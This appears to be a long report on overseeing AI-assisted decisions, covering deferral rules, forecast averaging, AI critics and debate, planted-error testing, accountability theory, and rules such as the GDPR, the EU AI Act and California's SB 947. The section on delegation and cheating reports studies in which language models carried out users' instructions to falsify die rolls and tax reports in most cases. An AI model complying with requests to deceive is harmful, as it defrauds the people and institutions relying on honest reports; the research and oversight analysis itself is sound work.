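Machines can also broaden the range of factors a person considers. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kanis and others in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem. Using the model did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when they were short of time.

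### Deferral by confidence

Under a deferral rule, the machine judges every case and its answer stands if its confidence is above a threshold. A person decides the rest. Compared with using the machine for everything, accuracy changes by

share of cases deferred × (person's accuracy on them − machine's accuracy on them).

A person who is worse than the machine overall can therefore still improve the result. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking system 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. They sent people the sentences on which no more than 62% of runs agreed.

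| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 deferred sentences |
|---|---|---|
| System | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |

The deferred sentences made up 14.6% of the total, so overall accuracy rose by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points, to 89.3%. Giving people the system's search results and quotations for the deferred sentences raised it to 91.3%.

An organisation might gain less, because each human verdict on a sentence combined five or six raters, who were less accurate individually. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences, although a range of other thresholds beat the system alone too. It is safer to choose the threshold on one set of past cases and measure the gain on another.

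Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral without testing it on people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a deferral rule had the highest accuracy of the methods it compared, but calculates that accuracy from answers people had given under a different arrangement. This assumes that people judge a case the same way after a machine has declined to judge it.

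In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with breathing failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They read the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one group saw all of a model's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

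About 89% of the predictions the researchers chose to hide were wrong. On these cases, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone, but only 50% when they saw the predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered only part of this loss. Clinicians who saw the deferral message also left more patients without treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI did. They may have taken the deferral to mean that the patient was healthy, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not. For these patients, a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

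A real system would probably do worse, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide. Without them, a system has to estimate which of its answers are wrong, and it will never defer errors made with high confidence. Having people check a random sample of the high-confidence cases, perhaps 5%, would show how common those errors are.

Disagreement between repeated runs of a forecast is a better reason to defer to a person than a probability near 50%, which is the right forecast for a coin toss. Runs that give 48%, 50% and 52% suggest that the system's answer is stable, while runs that give 10%, 50% and 90% suggest that it is not.

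### Averaging independent forecasts

Suppose a machine and a person both forecast a quantity such as monthly sales. The machine's typical error is m, the person's is h, and the correlation between their errors is r. A typical error here is the square root of the average squared error, and neither forecaster is consistently too high or too low. The average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of

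(m² + h² + 2rhm) / 4.

Averaging beats the machine alone when this is less than m², which means

h² + 2rhm < 3m².

If the machine is typically wrong by 10 units and the person by 14, averaging their estimates beats using the machine alone only when the correlation between their errors is below about 0.37. At a correlation of 0.3, the typical error falls to 9.7 units, but at 0.6 it rises to 10.8. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging helps as long as the person's typical error is less than 1.73 times the machine's.

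This is a reason to collect the person's forecast first. An analyst who has seen the machine's figure tends to move towards it and share its errors, which raises r.

The two forecasts don't need equal weights. The best weight for the person is

(m² − rhm) / (m² + h² − 2rhm),

or 27% in the example with a correlation of 0.3, and 12.5% with a correlation of 0.6. With these weights, the typical errors are 9.2 and 9.9, so the person now helps slightly even in the second case. But an organisation has to estimate the weights from past cases, and with few cases the estimates will be poor. When Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with market prices, the fitted weight for the system was about a third on their larger set of traded markets. On 76 ForecastBench questions the fitted weight was 87%, but it could plausibly have been anything from 42% to 100%. There the combination had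 a Brier score of 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075.

People who combine forecasts in their heads often treat overlapping evidence as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose an analyst starts at 50%, reads a news report and moves to 70%. A model given the same report also estimates 70%. If the analyst treats the model's estimate as fresh evidence, they will move to about 84%, even though there is no new evidence.

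*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who combined the information perfectly would always add something to the machine's answer. If the person neglects the overlap between their information and the machine's, the machine does better alone once its ability passes a certain level. When the two have largely the same information, the machine reaches that level as soon as it becomes better than the person. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses similar reasoning to work out when AI help improves human judgement, when it harms it and when the machine should work alone. To tell which case applies, an organisation needs to know the right answers and to have judgements from the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

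### Checking sources, base rates and arithmetic

A reviewer can check much of a forecast's reasoning long before the outcome is known. For each source, the reviewer can open the cited page and see whether the relevant passage supports the claim and is still current. It also helps to check where the source got its information, since five articles that repeat one news agency report count as only one piece of evidence.

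To check a base rate, the reviewer writes down which past events count and over what period, then counts them. Suppose a report gives a government a 5% chance of losing a confidence vote because governments have lost 2 of the last 40. If minority governments faced 8 of those votes and suffered both defeats, and the present government also lacks a majority, 25% is a better starting point. The report's count was accurate, but the votes faced by minority governments are a closer comparison. In Alur and colleagues' system, a supervisor agent looks up disputed base rates and can revise the forecast. The system uses the revised forecast only if the agent reports high confidence in the change, and otherwise keeps the simple average.

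Arithmetic is the easiest part to check. Suppose a merger needs three approvals, and the report puts the chance of the first at 80%, the second at 70% if the first is granted, and the third at 50% if the first two are granted. The chance of getting all three is then 28%, so a summary that puts it at "about even" is wrong whether or not the merger goes through.

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each citation can check 40 in two hours. A forecast for five years ahead takes five years to check, and even then a single outcome shows very little, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. An organisation would need about 170 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting that events its system rates at 70% happen only 60% of the time, and it would probably have replaced the system by the time they resolved. Until the forecasts resolve, it can check only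 the reasoning, and Recchia and colleagues show that confirming parts of an argument can increase reviewers' confidence in a wrong conclusion.

### Consistency checks

A reviewer can find some errors without any outside facts by checking whether a system's probabilities are consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite, for example, must add up to 100%. If a system gives a 62% chance that a government will fall this year and, when asked separately, a 51% chance that it will survive, the total is 113%, so at least one answer is wrong.

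The second answer implies a 49% chance that the government will fall, so a simple repair is to average 62% and 49%, which gives 55.5%. The chance of survival becomes 44.5%. If the two original probabilities are f and g, this repair reduces the total squared error on the two questions by

(f + g − 1)² / 2,

whatever happens to the government. Here the reduction is 0.13² / 2, or about 0.008.

Forecasts can also be checked against other rules of probability. An event cannot be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year, and two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Conditional forecasts must also fit the overall forecast. If a system gives a recession a 30% chance, and high unemployment an 80% chance with a recession and a 10% chance without one, the overall chance of high unemployment must be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. If the system gives 45%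 when asked for the overall chance directly, its forecasts are inconsistent.

The tester should ask each question in a separate session, since a model that can see its earlier answer can subtract it from 100%. Small mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs, so it is better to compare averages over several runs. These checks take minutes even for a forecast decades ahead, but passing them proves little, because a system that answers 50% to every question and its opposite always passes the first check.

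### A second model as critic

A reviewer who does not know where to look for faults in a model's answer can ask a second model to find them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested critics on code and logic tasks, with a weaker model as the judge. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit of a longer exchange between the two models, at lower cost.

Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairings where critics did not help, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had commented. Human judges may behave differently, but an organisation can test both conditions before it relies on a critic. It can give the critic and its reviewers the same past cases to see which is more accurate, and then check whether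 the reviewers open the sources that the critic disputes.

When a person uses an AI critic to check AI output, the person may not add anything. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which CriticGPT, a model that looks for mistakes in AI output, did better than individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than the model alone.

### Two models arguing before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested the method in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person answered true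 or false, then either questioned two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds or consulted a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly assigned side.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultations. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultations (lower is better). But 0.231 is barely better than the 0.25 for always stating 50% confidence, so even after debates people had only a slight idea of when they were right.

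The comparison gives debate an advantage, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas a real system gives its best answer. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants saw the model's own answer, and half of them first read its arguments for both options. Those who read the arguments did better than the others on questions the model got wrong. Overall they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant, and neither group beat the model's 75%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a debate or similar method had helped people more than seeing a leading model's preferred answer.

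*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consulting one adviser. The debate figures match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than tossing a coin. If the group's low starting point was partly bad luck, some of the improvement would have happened without the debate.

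Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked the case over and 62.2% afterwards. People who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, but only 28% were that sure.

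Replacing the human judge with a model would save time, but debate did not consistently make model judges more accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

### What reviewers already believe

The effect of an AI's argument depends on what the listener believed beforehand. The table shows how often people in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were right after consulting the single adviser.

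| Adviser | Person's first answer | Everyone | Mainstream views | Sceptical views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong | Right | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

People rarely corrected a mistake when the adviser supported it. When the adviser argued against a correct answer, people abandoned it about half the time. People with mainstream views were misled more often than sceptics, possibly because they were more inclined to trust an adviser that cited scientific sources, though the experiment did not test this. Some of these rates come from only about 40 consultations.

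Debate reduced these problems but did not remove them. Among people whose first answer was wrong, it corrected 61.5% of those who had been less than 40% sure and only 33.3% of those who had been more than 70% sure. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among less confident people, though the difference could have been due to chance. An organisation should therefore record what its reviewers believe before they read an AI's argument, and give important cases to reviewers who start from different views. If everyone on a review panel already expects a rival to withdraw from a market, they will put up little resistance to an AI's argument for the same conclusion.

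### Planted errors

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors in some of the reports they check. Suppose a manager puts one error into each of 50 reports over six months, mixed in with several hundred ordinary reports, and a reviewer catches 35 of the planted errors. The reviewer's hit rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 83%. If the same reviewer also found 21 genuine errors, and genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 21 / 0.7 = 30 genuine errors, and the reviewer missed about nine.

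The planted errors should copy mistakes the system has made, such as a citation that does not support its claim, a badly chosen base rate or a missing risk. An obvious spelling mistake would inflate the hit rate. The organisation may tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when or how often, because people search harder when they expect to find something. Someone must remove every planted error before the report reaches a decision maker.

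Recchia and colleagues' first experiment worked much like this test, because the researchers knew which of the model's answers were wrong. Each person had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 people (38%) got it right in the end. That figure overstates their skill. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model changed its answer during the conversation and argued for the correct one. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions will be less useful against a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

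The test also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who flags every report has a hit rate of 100%. Alur and colleagues used a language model to find search results that had leaked the outcome of a question, then examined 502 results by hand. The model had caught 16 of the 25 leaks, or 64%, but had also flagged 65 clean results, so only one flag in five was correct. Of the results it had not flagged, 98% were clean, which is only slightly above the 95% of all results that were clean.

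Planted errors measure only how well reviewers find mistakes that someone already knows are wrong. A manager can plant a citation in a five-year forecast knowing it is false, but cannot be as sure that a planted probability is wrong, because nobody yet knows the right one.

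## Who answers for a decision made by an AI system

Some errors in an AI system's output will get past even the most careful checks, and somebody has to answer for the decisions based on them. The system's accuracy does not determine who that is. Even a model that forecasts better than a company's directors has no duty to explain a decision to the shareholders, and no job or savings to lose if they reject the explanation.

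### The parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct to a particular audience, which Bovens calls a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also applies to a company.

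Suppose a board buys a competitor for $2 billion after an AI model estimates a 70% chance that the merger will pay off. Two years later, the expected savings have not appeared, and the company writes off half the price.

The directors must explain the purchase to the shareholders, because they approved it. The model can generate reasons for its 70% figure, but the shareholders also need to know why the directors trusted it, what else they read and which assumptions they tested. Publishing the model's full reasoning would not be enough for accountability, which Bovens distinguishes from transparency because publishing information does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it.

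The directors answer to several forums that apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Shareholders care whether the merger made money. A court asks whether the directors informed themselves and acted loyally, and a competition authority asks whether customers will pay more. The same evidence about the model may satisfy one forum and be irrelevant to another.

Bovens defines accountability to include the possibility of consequences, because without it the directors would only be volunteering information. Directors can lose their seats, bonuses and reputations. The company can also stop using the model or have it retrained, but in Bovens's terms that is control, which covers any means of directing behaviour. Retraining a model is closer to repairing a machine than to holding someone accountable, which works through explanation and judgement.

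It may also be hard to find out who caused the mistake. The model's developer, the analysts who wrote the prompt, the bank that supplied the figures and the chief executive who recommended the deal all contributed. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this problem of many hands.

| Approach | Who answers for the takeover | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The company, for example by paying a fine | The cost falls on shareholders, who have already lost money |
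| Hierarchical | The chair or chief executive | That person may have had little to do with the mistake |
| Collective | Every director equally | A director who voted against the deal takes the same blame |
| Individual | Each person according to their part | Outsiders have to find out who did what |

Bovens considers individual accountability the fairest basis for punishment. Holding individuals accountable requires good records, so a company that uses an AI model for decisions should log who chose the model, who wrote the question, which figures were entered and who read the answer.

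### Judging the process or the result

One failed merger is weak evidence of bad judgement, so shareholders could instead judge how the directors reached their decision.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, reviews experiments on whether people should answer for how they make a decision or for its result. People who expected to justify their process generally weighed the evidence more evenly than people who expected to answer only for the result, who were more likely, for example, to keep investing in a failing project. Accountability worked best when people knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. People tended to move towards the audience's views if they knew them, and to look for reasons why they had been right if they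 had already committed themselves.

Later research gives less support to judging the process alone. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each fact counts separately, but not on more complex tasks, where the meaning of one fact depends on others. Takeovers are usually complex in this way. Heavy debt, for example, may be harmless if the target's sales are steady and ruinous if they are not.

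In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge. People held accountable for both made better forecasts than the methods group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock also argue in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that the experiments favouring accountability for methods have blind spots.

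Accountability can also encourage people to tell an audience what it wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which advertising agency staff discussed an advertisement. Those who had to answer to others sometimes emphasized information their colleagues or clients would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information.

Agreeing with a model becomes the safe choice for directors if their company judges them only by whether they followed an approved procedure, and that procedure includes consulting the model. Albright suspects the same is true of some bail judges. A better procedure would have directors record their own estimates before consulting the model. The company can also judge directors by results. Takeovers are too rare to score, but it could score the smaller forecasts that go into each deal, such as the target's sales next quarter or the date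 of regulatory approval.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that when a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible. Andreas Matthias presented the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
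3. In those cases, neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for what it does.
4. The machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society has to live with the gap or find a way to fill it.

One reply is that responsibility does not require anyone to predict the particular harm. If a lender lets a system decide 10,000 loan applications, knowing that the system gets 2% wrong, the lender can expect about 200 mistakes even though it cannot tell which decisions will be wrong. The lender chose to take that risk, as a speeding driver does without knowing whom the car might hit. This reply is weaker when nobody knows the error rate, for instance because the system has only run in a growing economy, but someone still chose to use the system without knowing how often it fails.

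The claim about learning also fits some machines better than others. Many language models do not change while people use them, because the developer fixes their parameters before release. An organisation can therefore test the version that will make its decisions. It has less control if the developer replaces that version without notice, or if the system stores notes from earlier tasks and acts on them.

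Holding an AI system itself responsible would differ from holding a company responsible. The law makes companies pay damages even though they are not human, but a company acts through people who want to avoid the penalty, and it pays with its own money. Lawmakers could give an AI system legal personality and an insurance fund, which might compensate victims but could also help the people who chose to use the system avoid blame.

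The law can also assign liability in advance, regardless of who was at fault, as it does when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. This ensures that somebody compensates the victim. Defenders of the argument can still say that paying damages is different from deserving blame, and that victims may want to know who wronged them.

There is hardly any gap in the takeover, because the directors chose to rely on the model and could have refused. The argument is stronger when an organisation delegates decisions to a system, so that the system's output takes effect without anyone deciding the individual case.

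### Blame without control

Organisations can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled, and this protects the technology and its makers.

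One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed pilot error. Elish argues that automation contributed to the error, because it left pilots with little practice flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

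Office work can produce the same pattern. An analyst who has to approve 200 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If one of those decisions ruins a customer, the log will show that the analyst approved it. Before blaming the analyst, the company should ask whether the analyst had the relevant evidence, enough time to read it, and the freedom to reject an output without punishment. If not, the managers who designed the job should answer for the mistake.

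### Cheating through a machine

Delegation may also change what people are willing to have done on their behalf. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people roll a die in private and receive one cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time earns 60 cents.

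The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report their own rolls or to have a machine report them, and varied how people instructed the machine.

| Method | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing exact rules for the machine | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

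People cheated more when they did not have to spell out the cheating. A second experiment with 801 people produced much the same results. This time, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it, and about half did.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have counted as honest just 14% of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead, so the way they classified people cannot explain the whole difference.

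In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, and people did not request significantly more cheating from the AI agent than from the human. When the instructions called for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time. Many human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying.

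A fourth study used a tax game in which people could under-report their earnings and so reduce a donation to the Red Cross. The machines complied with about 60% of instructions to cheat fully. Köbis and colleagues put human agents' compliance at 25% to 40% across both games. This time people intended slightly more cheating when they delegated to machines. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of income, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

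Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning, placed at the end of the user's instructions, explicitly prohibited false reports in that particular task. General reminders about fairness are easier to use widely but worked less well. GPT-4 was easier to restrain than the newer models.

These models are several generations old, and the stakes were a few cents, so the compliance rates may not apply to current systems or to business decisions. The finding about vague goals depends less on the model, because it concerns what people ask for. An executive who tells a purchasing system to cut supplier costs by 10%, without setting limits, can later claim not to have known it would lie to suppliers. The company can prevent this by requiring written limits and holding whoever sets the goal responsible for the methods. Köbis and colleagues similarly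 advise against interfaces that make it easier to claim ignorance, and note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

### Directors and their advisers

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system cannot be one. The section also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees or board committees. The same protection applies when directors rely on any other person the company chose with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within that person's expertise.

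The section does not mention AI. A model is not an officer, an employee or a "person" in the ordinary sense, so directors who rely directly on its output may not have this protection. They have a better claim to it if a qualified adviser uses the model, checks the result and presents a report under the adviser's own name. Even then, the section leaves open how much the adviser or the directors must understand about the model.

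Directors must also inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for agreeing to sell the company after a meeting of about two hours. They had heard a 20-minute oral presentation and seen no written analysis of the price. A board that approved a takeover after reading one probability from a model would be in a similar position.

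But the directors in the takeover may not have to pay damages, even if they have to explain themselves in detail. Since 1986, Delaware has allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

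Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it is difficult to determine which decisions meet that description. Under European regulators' guidance, a decision with only token human involvement is still covered, and a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Neither the guidance nor the ruling sets a minimum amount of time or evidence for the reviewer, so a company may not know whether its review is sufficient until someone challenges it.

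Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system safely, according to the copy of the article on activeMind.legal.

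These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new deadline is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

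An overseer's awareness of over-reliance will be hard to enforce under the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts most of the burden on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it does not decide how much time the overseer has for each case. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a regulator who finds that an overseer accepted every output cannot tell from that alone whether the overseer was careless or the system was right.

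Neither European law would normally apply to the takeover itself, because buying a company is not a decision about an individual and is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The laws could apply later, if the merged company used an AI system to decide whom to dismiss.

### Dismissals in California

California passed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. The term "automated decision system" covers any software that uses statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces a human decision that materially affects people.

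An employer that relies primarily on an AI system for a decision about an employee must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice saying that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. The notice must name a contact for questions, and the employee can ask for a description of their data.

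The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law does not define "primarily". Courts will probably have to define it. An employer could avoid the review and the notice by claiming that the score was only one of many factors. The law makes this harder by putting the burden of proof on the employer once someone shows that it used such a system.

A larger weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a driver because of low customer ratings. A reviewer could see that the ratings are low and approve the dismissal without asking whether the driver works the late shift, when customers give everyone worse ratings. Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, says AI must remain a tool that humans control, according to his office. The bill requires a human to review the output, but that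 review may not amount to control.

Employees cannot sue directly under the new law, although the National Law Review expects some to try through another state law that lets workers enforce the labour code. The penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 1,000 people would owe $500,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. A large company could easily afford that. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which could be a stronger deterrent.

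The law is narrower than a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. The earlier bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and usually required notice before an employer used a system (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom called the bill overly broad and objected that it would require notices even from businesses using harmless tools.

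### The case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight of these systems can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most ask people to do something they cannot do reliably. Experiments show that reviewers often miss a system's errors and reject its correct answers. If people cannot oversee a system reliably, requiring them to do so does not fix a faulty tool. The rule can even help the tool spread, because an agency can answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

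Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and its AI tool gets 1,000 of them wrong. Reviewers check every decision. They catch 300 of the errors (30%) but also wrongly reverse 180 of the 9,000 correct decisions (2%). The agency still makes 880 mistakes, so review has reduced the error rate only from 10% to 8.8%. If officials made 800 mistakes a year before the agency adopted the tool, it should have kept the old system, but the promise of human review may have persuaded lawmakers to accept the new one.

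Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public would then be able to review the proposal before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

There is still a case for keeping the rules. A minority of bail judges improved on their algorithm, and child-protection workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence that such oversight works. A reviewer can also do things that have little to do with average accuracy, such as hearing a driver's explanation about the late shift or stopping a system that has obviously broken down. If lawmakers abolished the duty without replacing it, agencies could automate decisions without either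 a reviewer or evidence that the tool worked.

Green's proposal is compatible with the existing rules, because an agency can provide human reviewers and also measure how many errors they catch and how many they introduce. Without those measurements, the agency should not present human review as a reason to trust the tool.

### AI directors and an AI minister

A few organisations have announced that an AI system has joined their leadership. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed VITAL, an algorithm that analysed data on life-science companies, to its board with a vote on investments. But VITAL was not a director under Hong Kong law, and in practice the firm treated it as an observer. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC introduced its system, Aiden Insight, as a board observer without a vote.

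In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that its AI system, SKAI, would be a voting member of its board. If SKAI cast the deciding vote for a disastrous investment, nobody could question it about its duties as a director, sue it or ban it from future boards. The directors who voted with SKAI would have to answer for the decision, along with whoever gave SKAI its vote.

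In the best-known case, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella in September 2025 as a minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and did not appoint Diella as an ordinary minister. Rama therefore had to answer to parliament for Diella's decisions.

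## Deciding what to delegate, and in what stages

A gradual handover like the one Rama planned for Diella protects the public only if each step depends on how well the system performed in the previous one. An organisation that wants to delegate this way should first sort its decisions, because a system may be ready to reorder spare parts long before anyone can tell whether it should choose a factory site.

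### Sorting the decisions

The organisation needs to know what a mistake costs, whether it can undo one, how soon it learns the outcome and how many similar cases it has. The table gives rough values for an imaginary manufacturer.

| Decision | Cost of a mistake | Can the company undo it? | Wait for the outcome | Similar cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering spare parts | $200 | Yes, by returning them | Two weeks | 5,000 |
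| Selling to a customer on credit | $20,000 | No, once the goods have gone | Six months | 300 |
| Recalling a product | $5 million | Only partly | A few weeks | 1 |
| Buying a competitor | $1 billion | No | Several years | Fewer than 1 |

When mistakes are costly or irreversible, the company can lose more while it finds out whether the system works well. Finding out takes longer when there are few cases or feedback is slow. Measuring an error rate of about 4% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,500 cases. The manufacturer places that many parts orders in under four months, but it would take about five years to make that many credit decisions.

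Each class of decision should be defined narrowly. A system that has ordered bolts 5,000 times has no record of ordering turbines, even if both count as purchasing.

### From a silent trial to limited authority

The manufacturer can start by having the system record what it would have ordered while the buyers decide as usual, without seeing its answers. At this stage the system's mistakes do no harm, and it cannot influence the buyers' judgement. The company should also test a simple rule, such as reordering a part when stock falls below two weeks' use, because the rule may be good enough.

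If the buyers reject an order that the system would have placed, a silent trial cannot show how it would have turned out, which is the same problem researchers face with jailed defendants. The company can have an expert examine a random sample of the disagreements. The trial also cannot show whether suppliers will behave differently once they know they are dealing with a machine, so staff should try to trick the system before anyone outside can.

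In the next stage, the system advises the buyers, who record their own choice before seeing the system's and then decide. People often do worse with a system's advice than the system does alone, so a disappointing result at this stage does not always justify leaving decisions to the buyers. This stage is mainly useful for learning why buyers overrule the system. If their overrides are usually right, their reasons will show which facts the system lacks or which orders it should leave to them.

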